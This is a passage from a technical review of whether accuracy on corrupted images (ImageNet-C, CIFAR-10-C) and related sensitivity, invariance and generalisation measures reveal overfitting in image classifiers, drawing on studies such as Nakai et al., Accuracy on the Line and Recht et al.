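A separate experiment used new networks trained on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, with images altered by rotation, shifts and colour changes. The Gi-score beat simpler measures, such as average accuracy along the curve, in 14 of 16 comparisons. However, the experiment measured its "generalization gap" on altered test images, so this gap is closer to the train-to-corrupted gap than to the ordinary one. Only some of the networks had also been trained on the same alterations. The experiment therefore shows that altered training images can reveal how well a network copes with that alteration on new images, but it provides little evidence about overfitting itself.

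### Sensitivity to tiny changes

Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, found a strong link between the generalisation gap and sensitivity to random changes, provided that the changes are extremely small. Random changes may therefore still help reveal overfitting, despite the poor results for noise.

They measured how much each of the network's class probabilities changes when each input value changes slightly. Writing J for the table of these rates of change, the sensitivity at an image is:

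sensitivity = √( sum of all J² )

If one adds very weak Gaussian noise to the image, the average squared change in the network's output is approximately the noise variance times the square of this sensitivity. The measure therefore reflects the average effect of noise, without searching for harmful directions. Novak and colleagues averaged it over held-out images, which do not need labels.

They tested thousands of networks on four datasets, including 2,160 that fitted the CIFAR-10 training images perfectly. On all four, more sensitive networks tended to have larger gaps. They also compared pairs of networks that differed in only one respect. Networks trained on random labels were more sensitive and had larger gaps than those trained on true labels, as did networks trained without data augmentation compared with those trained with it.

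All the networks were fully connected, meaning that each unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer. Image classifiers such as VGGs and ResNets are built differently, so the result may not apply to them. Confidence may also explain part of the link between sensitivity and test performance. When a network is very confident, its probabilities hardly change, and networks are often less confident on images they misclassify. In line with this explanation, sensitivity was a worse guide to test performance when Novak and colleagues calculated it from the raw class scores instead of the probabilities.

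A second measure was less successful. It counted how often any unit inside the network switched from one mode of operation to another as an image moved sideways in small steps. The count did not generally correlate with the generalisation gap, because larger networks have more units that can switch.

The contrast with ordinary noise tests is probably due to the strength of the alteration. A tiny change shows how steeply the network's output varies around a natural image. The noise in ImageNet-C is strong enough to hide detail, so accuracy also depends on how well the network recognises objects without that detail.

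### Invariance and accuracy

The largest ImageNet study of this kind is by Deng, Gould and Zheng (2022), in *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization*. They tested 150 ImageNet networks and 90 CIFAR-10 networks on held-out images that they had rotated by 90, 180 or 270 degrees, or turned grey. They define effective invariance for one image as:

- √(p × p′) if the network predicts the same class before and after the change, where p and p′ are its confidence in the two predictions
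- 0 if it predicts different classes

A network's score is the average over all images. On the ImageNet validation set, the correlation between this score and clean accuracy was 0.93 for rotation and above 0.86 for greyscale. On the CIFAR-10 test set, it was above 0.92 for both.

These strong correlations are with accuracy rather than the generalisation gap. "Generalization" in the title means accuracy on new images, and the study does not use training accuracy.

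Part of the correlation also comes from the definition itself. If an alteration changed nothing, the score would equal the network's average confidence, which tends to be higher for more accurate networks. Confidence is probably not the whole explanation, because an alternative measure that only compares the two sets of class probabilities also correlated with accuracy on the validation set, at −0.86 (negative because it measures disagreement). But on a collection of drawings and other artistic versions of ImageNet objects, the alternative measure's correlation fell almost to zero (−0.17), while the correlation for effective invariance stayed at 0.93.

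Deng and colleagues also used ImageNet-C, but for a different purpose. For each of three networks, they calculated accuracy and invariance on every corrupted version of the test set, and found a correlation above 0.93 between the two. Invariance can therefore be used to identify which corruptions a network handles badly, even without labels. This helps to predict accuracy on corrupted images, but not to detect overfitting.

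### Do worst-case changes work better?

The methods differ from corruption accuracy, and from each other, in several ways at once.

| Method | Images | How the change is chosen | Strength | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption accuracy | Held-out | Same for every network | Average of five | Tested here for the gap |
| Werpachowski and colleagues | Training or test | Worst shift for the network | Up to five pixels | Dependence on the images |
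| Aithal and colleagues | Training | Mostly the same for every network | One per alteration | Gap |
| Natekar and Sharma | Training | Random partner from the same class | Half-and-half | Gap |
| Schiff and colleagues | Training | Random partner | Whole curve | Gap |
| Novak and colleagues | Held-out | Average over all directions | Close to zero | Gap |
| Deng and colleagues | Held-out | Same for every network | One per alteration | Accuracy |

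The clearest theoretical argument is for testing worst-case changes rather than average ones. A network divides the space of possible images into regions, one for each label, separated by decision boundaries. If it memorises its training images, these boundaries may bend tightly around them. The network then labels each training image correctly, but a small change in some particular direction may cause a mistake. An attacker searches for that direction, while corruptions don't depend on where the boundaries are and will usually miss it.

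Having more pixels makes this worse. Suppose the nearest boundary is flat and lies at distance d from an image. An attacker needs a change of length d in exactly the right direction. Gaussian noise is spread over all directions, so its total length is about √D times its typical size in any one of them, where D is the number of colour values in the image. The noise must therefore be about √D times as long as the attacker's change to have even a one-in-six chance of crossing the boundary. That is about 55 times as long for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 colour values, and about 388 times as long for a 224 by 224 pixel ImageNet image.

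Werpachowski and colleagues' results only partly fit the argument. The strongest shifts revealed that VGG16 depended on its training images, but random shifts did not. The smallest successful shifts also failed to reveal this, although they make the network misclassify exactly the same images as the strongest ones, so finding a nearby mistake was not enough. The strongest and smallest shifts differ in which shifted copy they select, and therefore in the weights. The strongest shifts more often turn several images into the same one, which lowers the weights of the new mistakes and raises those of the old ones.

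Natekar and Sharma provide more direct evidence that boundaries matter. They altered training images by changing contrast, mirroring and zooming, then calculated two measures from the same altered images. One was the network's loss, a number that rises when it gives the correct label a low probability. The other was the approximate distance to the nearest decision boundary:

distance ≈ (score of the top class − score of the runner-up) / how fast this difference can change

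| Measure on the same altered images | CIFAR-10, VGG-like | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 1.5 | 6.6 |
| Distance to the boundary | 5.7 | 44.6 |

Distance was a much better predictor on SVHN and a somewhat better one on CIFAR-10, where both scores are low. On SVHN, distance on unaltered images already scored 40.0, so most of the advantage there came from measuring distance rather than from altering the images. On the four final tasks, the distance measure averaged only 9.3, and Natekar and Sharma's winning entry beat it on all four.

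The other comparisons isolate the effect of worst-case changes less well. When Aithal and colleagues added a worst-case change to their list of alterations, the public score fell from 40.9 to 33.7, but they changed several penalties at the same time. Pavlitskaya and colleagues' spatial attacks ranked networks by gap better than Gaussian noise did, but shifting an image is also a different kind of change from adding noise. Blending and tiny random changes also gave good results, so a method can predict the gap without a worst-case search.

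A fair test would compare how random and most harmful versions of the same kind of change, at the same strength, affect many networks with known generalisation gaps. Werpachowski and colleagues' comparison of random and strongest shifts comes closest, but it covers only one trained VGG16.

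## Do the same properties of a network predict both gaps?

There is also an indirect way to look for a link between overfitting and weakness under corruption. If one fault caused both the generalisation gap and the corruption drop, any property of a network that predicted the first should also predict the second. Researchers have proposed dozens of predictors of the generalisation gap, called generalisation measures, and two studies from 2026 tested them on both clean and corrupted images.

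### What the measures are

One can calculate a generalisation measure from the trained network and its training images, sometimes with a record of how training went. The main families are:

| Family | Typical measure |
|---|---|
| Norms | The overall size of the network's weights |
| Margins | How far the correct class's score lies above the best wrong class's score |
| Sharpness | How much the training loss rises when the weights change slightly |
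| Gradients | How strongly the loss reacts to a small change in the weights or the image |
| Calibration | How well the network's confidence matches its accuracy |
| Information criteria | A penalty for complexity, such as twice the number of weights |

Sharpness has the best record of these. One common version is:

sharpness = L(w + ρu) − L(w)

w stands for all the network's weights, and L is the training loss, which is high when the network gives correct labels a low probability. u is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and ρ is the length of a small step. If the loss stays low after the step, the network does not depend on the exact values of its weights. If the loss rises sharply, training may have tuned the weights to details of particular training images.

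### Their record on clean images

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, made the first large comparison. They trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks (the family that includes VGGs and ResNets) on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, varying seven settings: batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, width, weight decay (the penalty on large weights) and optimiser (the algorithm that updates the weights). They then tested how well 40 measures ranked the networks by generalisation gap.

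Their basic tool was Kendall's rank correlation:

score = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

Like Spearman's, it runs from −1 to 1. A score of 0.2 means that the measure orders about 60% of pairs correctly.

A measure that only detects depth could score well over a mixed pool of networks, as it could in the later PGDL competition. Jiang and colleagues therefore introduced a "granulated" score. They put networks into small groups whose members differed in only one setting, calculated the score within each group and averaged the results.

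Suppose three networks differ only in learning rate. Their values on a measure are 1, 2 and 3, and their generalisation gaps are 10, 14 and 12 points. The measure orders two of the three pairs correctly, so the group scores (2 − 1) / 3 = 0.33. If a second group scores 1, the average is 0.67. In Jiang and colleagues' pool, a measure that captured depth perfectly and was otherwise random would score 0.362 over all pairs, but its granulated score would be only 0.11.

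Sharpness-based measures did best overall. Measures of gradient noise and training speed also had some success. Many norm-based measures did badly, and for some of them a larger norm went with a smaller gap, the opposite of what was expected.

Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, objected to the averaging. They wanted to know how badly a measure can fail, so they calculated its sign-error separately for each small change of settings and looked at the worst result. The sign-error is the share of pairs that a measure puts in the wrong order, which would be 0.5 for a coin flip.

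They compared 24 measures on more than 1.6 million pairs of training runs, again on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Each measure was wrong every time for at least one change of settings. Most measures predicted the effect of changing the training set size well, but none reliably predicted the effect of changing width and depth. The norms that had done poorly on average did better than the other measures when the learning rate changed.

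Dziugaite and colleagues also explain why a norm can predict generalisation without causing it. Multiplying every weight of a simple linear classifier by ten makes its norm ten times larger but does not change the label it gives any image. A norm can therefore reflect how training went in one set of experiments and fail to predict generalisation in another. *Position* (2025) argues that many generalisation measures for deep learning are fragile.

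So the measures were already unreliable on clean images. One measure's failure on corrupted images is weak evidence that the two gaps differ, because it may be a poor measure. The pattern across many measures is stronger evidence.

### From clean to corrupted images

Nakai and colleagues, whose three gaps match the ones used here, extended the comparison to CIFAR-10-C and to CIFAR-10-P, the small-image counterpart of ImageNet-P. They trained a simple three-layer network, a 32-layer ResNet and a Network-in-Network design for 100 epochs on 80% of the CIFAR-10 training images, and used the other 20% for validation. They varied the optimiser, learning rate, batch size, dropout, weight decay and random seed, and also varied depth and width for the Network-in-Network design. This produced 12,975 finished runs.

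They calculated 40 measures for these runs without using any corrupted images, then compared them with the gaps. The table gives granulated scores for some of the measures on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10-C, averaged over the three designs. A positive score means higher values of the measure go with larger gaps.

| Measure | Generalisation gap | Train-to-corrupted gap | Corruption drop |
|---|---|---|---|
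| Adaptive sharpness (tries several step lengths) | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Sharpness × distance from the starting weights | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Path norm (combines the sizes of the layers' weights) | 0.14 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| Maximum calibration error | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Weight norm | 0.03 | −0.04 | −0.06 |
| Input-gradient norm | −0.03 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Training loss | −0.10 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

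All these scores are low. Even the highest, 0.21, means that the measure orders only about 60% of pairs correctly.

Sharpness carried over best as a predictor from the generalisation gap to the train-to-corrupted gap. Path norm predicted the generalisation gap about as well as sharpness did but was useless for predicting the train-to-corrupted gap. The input-gradient norm, which measures how much the loss changes when the image changes slightly, predicted the train-to-corrupted gap fairly well but did not predict the generalisation gap at all. Nakai and colleagues conclude that success on clean images does not reliably carry over to corrupted ones.

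The results also depend on the network's design. For the Network-in-Network designs, calibration measures had an average score of 0.355 on the train-to-corrupted gap, the highest of any family, but −0.016 on the generalisation gap. For the other two designs, calibration scored below 0.1 on both gaps.

### The correlation that is built in

Any agreement between the first two columns of the table needs care, because the train-to-corrupted gap is the generalisation gap plus the corruption drop. Suppose the two parts vary independently, with standard deviations s₁ for the generalisation gap and s₂ for the drop. The correlation between the generalisation gap and the train-to-corrupted gap is then

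s₁ / √(s₁² + s₂²)

The train-to-corrupted gap is the generalisation gap plus the drop in accuracy from clean to corrupted test images. If these two parts are uncorrelated and vary equally, the generalisation gap still has a correlation of 0.71 with the train-to-corrupted gap. If the drop has twice the standard deviation of the generalisation gap, the correlation is 0.45. A measure that predicts only the generalisation gap will therefore tend to predict the train-to-corrupted gap too.

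Nakai and colleagues checked for this by repeating the analysis with the corruption drop, which does not include training accuracy. The signals generally became weaker; the one for adaptive sharpness, for example, fell from 0.14 to 0.06. They note that several measures still had some predictive value, so the shared term does not fully explain the signals.

A more direct test is to correlate the published scores of all 40 measures for one gap with their scores for another. The correlation is 0.38 between the generalisation gap and the train-to-corrupted gap, but only 0.02 between the generalisation gap and the corruption drop. So measures that predicted overfitting well were no better than the others at predicting the extra loss of accuracy under corruption. The three best predictors of the corruption drop were the input-gradient norm, a measure of flatness and a measure of gradient noise,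 and all three had slightly negative scores for the generalisation gap.

This is fairly strong evidence against a single common cause, but the figure of 0.02 has two problems. Many of the 40 measures are closely related, so they provide much less evidence than 40 independent measures would. A change in clean accuracy alone also moves the corruption drop and the generalisation gap in opposite directions, which could hide a weak positive link.

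### Learning rate and weight decay

The scores for single settings show where the two gaps separate. In groups of networks that differed only in weight decay, the weight norm had these average scores:

- generalisation gap: 0.29
- train-to-corrupted gap: −0.18
- corruption drop: −0.29

Weight decay is a standard remedy for overfitting, and stronger weight decay makes the weights smaller. These scores therefore suggest that networks with stronger weight decay tended to have smaller generalisation gaps but larger corruption drops.

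Higher clean accuracy could explain part of this. But the train-to-corrupted gap, which does not depend on clean accuracy, also tended to be larger with stronger weight decay, so either training accuracy rose or corruption accuracy fell. The latter seems more likely, because weight decay normally makes the training images harder to fit. The scores are modest and averaged over three designs, so they show only a tendency.

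Other measures show the same reversal. When only weight decay varied, the input-gradient norm scored −0.25 for the generalisation gap and 0.17 for the train-to-corrupted gap, so a rule for interpreting the norm learned from clean images would have predicted the wrong direction for corrupted ones.

The results for learning rate were different. The input-gradient norm scored 0.26 for the generalisation gap and 0.20 for the train-to-corrupted gap, but −0.08 for the corruption drop. Its apparent success on the train-to-corrupted gap came from the generalisation gap, which that measure includes.

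Nakai and colleagues also calculated sign-errors, as Dziugaite and colleagues had recommended. They compared repeated runs from two configurations that differed in one setting and counted how often a measure put the train-to-corrupted gaps in the wrong order. For the Network-in-Network designs on CIFAR-10-C, many measures had average sign-errors near or above 0.5 when the learning rate changed, and did very badly on some comparisons. When weight decay changed, a wider range of measures ordered the networks fairly well. A measure with a good average score can therefore mislead someone choosing a learning rate.

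### Choosing a network by its measures

Rank correlations count every pair of networks equally, but in practice people usually want to pick one good network. Nakai and colleagues therefore let each measure choose a network from a set of candidates with the same design. The aim was the smallest train-to-corrupted gap, and they scored each choice by its normalised regret:

normalised regret = (chosen gap − smallest gap) / (largest gap − smallest gap)

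If the candidates' gaps run from 20 to 40 points and the measure picks a network with a gap of 23, the regret is 3 / 20 = 0.15. The best possible choice scores 0 and the worst scores 1.

The main analysis covers 26 sets of candidates, half tested on CIFAR-10-C and half on CIFAR-10-P. It includes only runs with a training loss of at most 0.01, a limit that Nakai and colleagues did not set in advance. The table's last column shows the results without this limit.

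| Way of choosing | C and P | C only | C and P, no loss limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness × distance from the starting weights | 0.132 | 0.160 | 0.071 |
| Input-gradient norm | 0.135 | 0.149 | 0.144 |
| Sharpness | 0.144 | 0.165 | 0.243 |
| Clean validation accuracy | 0.178 | 0.170 | 0.300 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.206 | 0.244 | 0.286 |
| Random choice | 0.394 | 0.425 | 0.478 |

The best measures did much better than chance, but on CIFAR-10-C they hardly beat clean validation accuracy, which is far easier to calculate. The 95% intervals there are 0.07 to 0.24 for the input-gradient norm and 0.07 to 0.30 for clean validation accuracy. They overlap almost completely and may be too narrow, since some of the candidate sets share a design or even the same trained runs.

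The loss limit keeps training accuracy almost fixed, so the train-to-corrupted gap is nearly the same as error on corrupted images. When a network mislabels an image, it gives the correct label a probability of at most one half, which adds at least 0.69 to the total loss. An average loss of 0.01 therefore means that the network labels at least 98.6% of its training images correctly. This makes it unsurprising that clean validation accuracy works well for choosing between candidates. Training accuracy barely differs between them, and choosing by it gave a regret of 0.383 on CIFAR-10-C, not far from chance.

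Without the limit, the candidates include networks that have learned little, which can have very small gaps. That probably explains why sharpness multiplied by distance from the starting weights then does so well. This measure is low when the weights have hardly moved, so selecting for low values tends to favour networks that have barely trained. Selecting by clean validation accuracy favours accurate networks instead, and the regret rises to 0.300. A low regret therefore does not imply high accuracy on corrupted images.

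Regret also varied with severity. On CIFAR-10-C at severity 1, choosing by clean validation accuracy gave a regret of 0.129 and choosing by sharpness gave 0.138. At severity 5, the regrets were 0.365 and 0.103 respectively. Clean accuracy may therefore be a good guide to performance under mild corruption but a poor one under strong corruption. However, there were only five sets of candidates at severity 1 and four at severity 5, so a few unusual sets could have produced this difference.

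One result suggests a link between the gaps. Nakai and colleagues also used results on one kind of image to choose a measure for another. On CIFAR-10-C, a measure chosen for its success on clean images had a regret of 0.207, compared with 0.274 for a measure chosen on CIFAR-10-P and 0.421 for a random choice of network. When the target was the corruption drop, the regret was 0.295 for the measure chosen on clean images and 0.449 for random choice. Success on clean images therefore helped somewhat, at least among networks that met the loss limit. With ten sets of candidates, the intervals are wide, and for the corruption drop they overlap with chance.

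### How far the results reach

All of this evidence comes from small images and fairly small convolutional networks. Nakai and colleagues did not test ImageNet-C, transformers (the design behind many current image models) or modern training methods that rely heavily on data augmentation. They regard their rankings of the measures as exploratory.

Even moving from one small design to another was difficult. For the ResNet, the best family of measures had an average regret of 0.307, only slightly better than the 0.364 for random choice. For the Network-in-Network designs, the calibration family averaged 0.136, compared with 0.425 for random choice. The weak ResNet result matters most for ImageNet-C because, of the three designs, the ResNet is closest to the networks that researchers usually test on that benchmark.

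The corruptions were also narrower than the dataset names suggest. In the test that transferred measures between CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P, the images from both datasets had Gaussian noise at severity 3, as did the CIFAR-10-P images in the main correlation analysis. A measure that predicts the effect of noise may not predict the effect of other corruptions, such as blur.

### The geometry of a network's features

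Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, studied a different kind of property. Just before its final layer, a network turns each image into a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. The points for each class form a cloud, and the shapes of these clouds may show what sort of features the network has learned.

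Two of their markers matter most. Effective dimension is roughly the number of directions in which a cloud spreads, with more weight on the points that matter for telling classes apart. Effective utility runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the network squeezes the clouds more than is needed to separate them. Chou and colleagues suggest that low values of both are a sign that the features are too specialised to the training classes.

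They trained ResNets, VGGs and other convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with a range of learning rates and amounts of weight decay. To test how well the features worked on new classes, they replaced each network's final layer and trained only the new layer on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 other classes. Networks with low effective dimension and utility did worse on CIFAR-100, even when their accuracy on CIFAR-10 was almost the same.

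The markers also worked for pretrained ImageNet networks. Chou and colleagues took 20 designs that each came with two sets of weights and used the markers to predict which set would do better on nine other datasets. The markers gave a clear prediction in 126 comparisons, and 92 of those predictions (73%) were correct. Choosing the set with the higher ImageNet accuracy was right only 37% of the time.

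The same approach failed on CIFAR-10-C, where clean test accuracy was the best predictor of accuracy on corrupted images, although it did not work in every case. Chou and colleagues give results for six corruption types (Gaussian noise, fog, brightness, contrast, pixelation and JPEG compression), and the relation between geometry and accuracy differed among them. Handling new classes thus appears to depend on different properties from handling corrupted images of familiar classes.

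All the CIFAR-10 networks had a training accuracy above 99%, so their generalisation gaps depended almost entirely on their clean accuracy. The success of clean accuracy as a predictor is therefore not evidence of a link with overfitting.

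## Does corruption accuracy say more than clean test accuracy does?

Networks that do well on clean images usually do well on corrupted ones too. If clean accuracy predicted corruption accuracy perfectly, testing on corrupted images would reveal nothing more about overfitting. Several large comparisons, some with thousands of networks, show how closely the two accuracies are related in practice.

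### What a straight line would imply

Let T be clean accuracy and C corruption accuracy, both in per cent, and suppose that all the networks in a comparison lie on a straight line:

C = a + bT

The corruption drop is then:

T − C = (1 − b)T − a

Five invented networks show the consequences for b = 0.8 and a = −20.

| Network | Training accuracy | T | C | Generalisation gap | Corruption drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
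| D | 100% | 90% | 52% | 10 points | 38 points |
| E | 100% | 80% | 44% | 20 points | 36 points |
| F | 100% | 70% | 36% | 30 points | 34 points |
| G | 92% | 80% | 44% | 12 points | 36 points |
| H | 72% | 70% | 36% | 2 points | 34 points |

Networks D, E and F fit their training images perfectly, so their generalisation gap is 100 − T, where T is clean test accuracy. Corruption accuracy falls by exactly 0.8 points for each extra point of gap, so the two are perfectly correlated. But clean test accuracy alone is enough to calculate the gap.

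Corruption accuracy is less closely related to the generalisation gap when training accuracies differ. E and G have the same corruption accuracy but gaps of 20 and 12 points. H has the smallest gap, although its corruption accuracy is as low as F's.

The gap narrows as clean accuracy rises only if training accuracy rises by less than one point for each point of clean accuracy. If training accuracy rises faster than that, the link reverses, and the networks with the best corruption accuracy will tend to be the most overfitted.

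When b is below 1, the corruption drop grows with clean accuracy, so D has the largest drop even though it generalises better than E and F. With b = 1.1 and a = −45, the drops for D, E and F would instead be 36, 37 and 38 points, and a larger drop would go with a larger generalisation gap.

Real networks never lie exactly on a line, so a more realistic equation has an error term:

C = a + bT + e

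For someone who already knows a network's clean accuracy, e is the only part of corruption accuracy that could provide new information about overfitting.

### How closely real networks follow the line

*Accuracy on the Line* covers about 3,000 trained models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks. It rescales all accuracies with the probit function, which converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. The lines are straighter on this scale, especially when accuracies vary widely.

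The scale also affects how one reads a drop in accuracy. Suppose fog lowers every network's accuracy by one probit unit. A network with 97.7% clean accuracy then falls to 84%, a drop of 14 points, while one with 84% falls to 50%, a drop of 34 points. The simple equation with a and b is therefore only an approximation over a limited range of accuracies.

On CIFAR-10-C, the fit depends on the corruption type. Eight of the 19 types (the standard 15 plus four extra) follow a clear line, with an R² of about 0.94 or more: fog, brightness, snow, frost, defocus blur, elastic distortion, spatter and saturation. Fog has the best published fit, at 0.990, while Gaussian noise reaches only 0.44 and some types show no line. *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line* (2023) also lists Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10-C among the shifts with the weakest correlations.

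Even when R² is high, individual networks can lie some distance from the line. If corruption accuracies in a pool have a standard deviation of 10 points, the typical error of the line is about 1 point at an R² of 0.99, 2.4 points at 0.94 and 7.5 points at 0.44. R² also tends to be higher when a pool includes very weak classifiers, as this one does, because they greatly widen the range of accuracies.

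Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues (2022), in *Models Out Of Line*, made similar comparisons with narrower pools of models. For CIFAR-10 they used three network designs and three families of pruning methods. For ImageNet they used 28 standard networks and five from an ImageNet-C leaderboard. The table shows how well clean accuracy predicted accuracy on each corruption, measured by R².

| Corruption | CIFAR-10-C, *Accuracy on the Line* | CIFAR-10-C, pruned networks | ImageNet-C, 33 networks |
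|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.94 | 0.89 to 0.97 | – |
| Contrast | – | 0.66 to 0.91 | 0.60 |
| Defocus blur | about 0.94 or more | 0.39 to 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Pixelate | – | 0.33 to 0.61 | – |
| Gaussian noise | 0.44 | 0.10 to 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Impulse noise | – | 0.00 to 0.50 | – |

For one family of pruning, networks with higher clean accuracy tended to do worse on images corrupted by Gaussian noise, impulse noise or pixelation.

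*Accuracy on the Line* reports that, for many corruption types, the relationship between clean and corrupted accuracy is closer to linear on ImageNet-C than on CIFAR-10-C. The figures for Gaussian noise fit this pattern, but those for contrast do not. The ImageNet pool includes five networks from the robustness leaderboard, which may have weakened the linear fit.

### Why noise is different

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how a line can arise. Each network has a level of skill, s, and each image has a difficulty. If the difficulties follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then:

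accuracy in probit units = (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)

If a corruption changes only μ and σ, it makes the images harder in the same way for every network, and accuracy on the corrupted images is a linear function of clean accuracy. This relationship no longer holds if the corruption hurts some networks more than others of equal skill.

*Accuracy on the Line* gives a mathematical reason why noise might do this. In its model, the images of each class form a cloud of points, and a linear classifier separates two clouds. The classifiers stay close to a line if the shift stretches the clouds equally in all directions. Gaussian noise instead has the largest effect in directions where the images vary little, as in Mallinar and colleagues' analysis.

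The researchers tested this explanation on CIFAR-10 by replacing ordinary noise with noise that varied in the same pattern as the images. R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93, which is good evidence for the explanation.

The same theory provides one of the better arguments for a link with overfitting. In a simulation, linear classifiers with stronger weight decay did better under noise than their clean accuracy predicted. Since weight decay usually reduces overfitting, e would be higher for less overfitted classifiers. But in Nakai and colleagues' results for real networks on CIFAR-10-C, stronger weight decay tended to go with larger corruption drops.

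### Effective robustness

The error term e has a name, effective robustness, which comes from *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. Its researchers give an example of two models. One falls from 80% accuracy on standard images to 75% on shifted ones, and the other from 90% to 76%. The second is more accurate on both sets, but its drop is 14 points rather than 5. To separate robustness from general accuracy, they define:

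effective robustness = accuracy on shifted images − β(accuracy on standard images)

Here β is the accuracy that the line for ordinary networks predicts. If the line predicts 40% and a network scores 46%, its effective robustness is 6 points.

A useless network can have high effective robustness, because a training method might lower accuracy on both standard and shifted images, but less on the shifted ones. The researchers therefore also report relative robustness, the change in accuracy on shifted images compared with the same network without the special training.

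*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* fits β, which predicts a network's accuracy on shifted images from its clean accuracy, to 78 standard ImageNet networks and then examines a larger pool of 204. Effective robustness is the accuracy a network achieves beyond that prediction. Effective robustness to corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, the new set of photographs that Recht and colleagues collected. For adversarial attacks, the correlation with ImageNetV2 was −0.05. If corruption tests revealed a general ability to handle new images, the first correlation should have been higher.

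However, the linear fit for standard networks on ImageNetV2 is almost perfect (r² rounds to 1.00), so there was little effective robustness on those photographs to predict. The correlation was therefore likely to be low even if corruption tests measure something useful.

### Does overfitting move networks off the line?

The same researchers trained ImageNet networks on a half, a quarter, an eighth, a sixteenth and a thirty-second of the usual training images. In Pavlitskaya and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, shrinking the training set widened the generalisation gap more than any other method did. In the ImageNet experiment, it lowered accuracy on both the standard photographs and the new ones, but the networks stayed on the same line relating the two accuracies.

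*Accuracy on the Line* varied regularisation, training time and the amount of data, and found the same result for fog on CIFAR-10-C, even with training sets as small as 1,000 images. In these experiments, anything that changed how much the networks overfitted moved them along the line relating clean accuracy to fog accuracy, and hardly ever off it, so accuracy on foggy images gave almost no information beyond clean accuracy.

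Fog is one of the corruption types with the best fit, so the result may not apply to noise. Overfitting could have more effect on accuracy under noise, but the direct evidence is discouraging. When Pavlitskaya and colleagues added Gaussian noise to training images, the overfitted VGGs tended to lose accuracy more gradually than the others.

Rezaei and Sabokrou's 11 CIFAR-10 networks give a more favourable result. After the same adjustment for clean accuracy, the correlation between the generalisation gap and accuracy on altered images is −0.75, so the more overfitted networks tended to do worse on altered images than their clean accuracy predicts. This result depends heavily on one network with a gap of 16 points, whose accuracy on altered images is about 7 points lower than predicted. Without it, the correlation is −0.35, which is far from significant for ten networks. Severe overfitting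 may therefore reduce accuracy on altered images below what clean accuracy predicts, but ordinary differences in overfitting are too small to detect this way.

### Which case fits real ImageNet networks?

The twelve ImageNet networks that Rohlfs tested have training accuracies from 73.2% for AlexNet to 96.3% for Wide ResNet 101-2, so clean test accuracy alone does not determine the generalisation gap.

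| Network | Training accuracy | Clean accuracy | Generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 73.2% | 56.6% | 16.6 points |
| GoogLeNet | 77.1% | 69.8% | 7.3 points |
| EfficientNet-b7 | 84.1% | 73.9% | 10.2 points |
| DenseNet-201 | 89.5% | 76.9% | 12.6 points |
| Wide ResNet 101-2 | 96.3% | 78.8% | 17.5 points |
| ResNeXt-101 | 95.5% | 79.3% | 16.2 points |

Across the twelve networks, the rank correlation between clean accuracy and the gap is 0.36, whereas it would be −1 if every network had fitted its training images perfectly. Without AlexNet, which has the lowest clean accuracy and a wide gap, the correlation rises to 0.63. Among the other eleven, training accuracy rose by about 1.5 points for each point of clean accuracy, so the more accurate networks tended to have wider gaps.

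This is the reversed case from the algebra. If corruption accuracy rises with clean accuracy, as it usually does, the ImageNet networks with the best corruption accuracy will tend to be somewhat more overfitted than the rest, so low corruption accuracy would be a misleading sign of overfitting. This conclusion combines separate studies, since Rohlfs did not test the networks on ImageNet-C.

The networks come from papers dated 2014 to 2020. Some of the accuracies may be too low. Rohlfs cropped every image to 224 pixels and measured 69.5% for Inception v3, while Recht and colleagues measured 78.0% for a version of the same design. Inception v3 normally takes larger images, which may explain the difference. An unsuitable image size would affect both training and validation images, so it should distort the gap between training and validation accuracy less than the accuracies themselves.

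The slope b is harder to estimate. The 2019 scores imply that corruption accuracy rises by about 18 points between AlexNet and ResNet-50 while clean accuracy rises by 20, so b is about 0.9. But for the 33 ImageNet networks in Fridovich-Keil and colleagues' pool, the slopes on the probit scale are 1.28 for contrast, 1.39 for defocus blur and 1.73 for Gaussian noise. These slopes put b above 1 for a network with 76% clean accuracy and a corruption accuracy between 24% and 76%. The corruption drop can therefore grow or shrink as networks become more accurate, depending on the corruption type and the networks compared.

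### New photographs also lower accuracy

A drop in accuracy on new images, even uncorrupted ones, is not in itself evidence of overfitting. Recht and colleagues showed this by building three new ImageNet test sets from one pool of images. They asked online workers which images showed the intended object, and recorded the share of workers who selected each one. The test sets differ only in how the researchers used these shares to choose images.

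| How they chose the pictures | Average share of workers who selected them | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the shares in the original validation set | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At random from pictures with a share of at least 70% | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The pictures with the highest shares | 93% | +2.1 points |

The networks, their training images and their generalisation gaps were the same in all three tests. Only the test images differed, and this changed a 12-point drop into a 2-point gain. A large drop on corrupted images may likewise mean only that those images are hard to recognise.

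Test-set overfitting is also unlikely to be the main cause of the 12-point drop, because later networks' lead over earlier ones grows on the new photographs. But Recht and colleagues acknowledge that their results can't rule out test-set overfitting that adds about the same amount to every network's drop.

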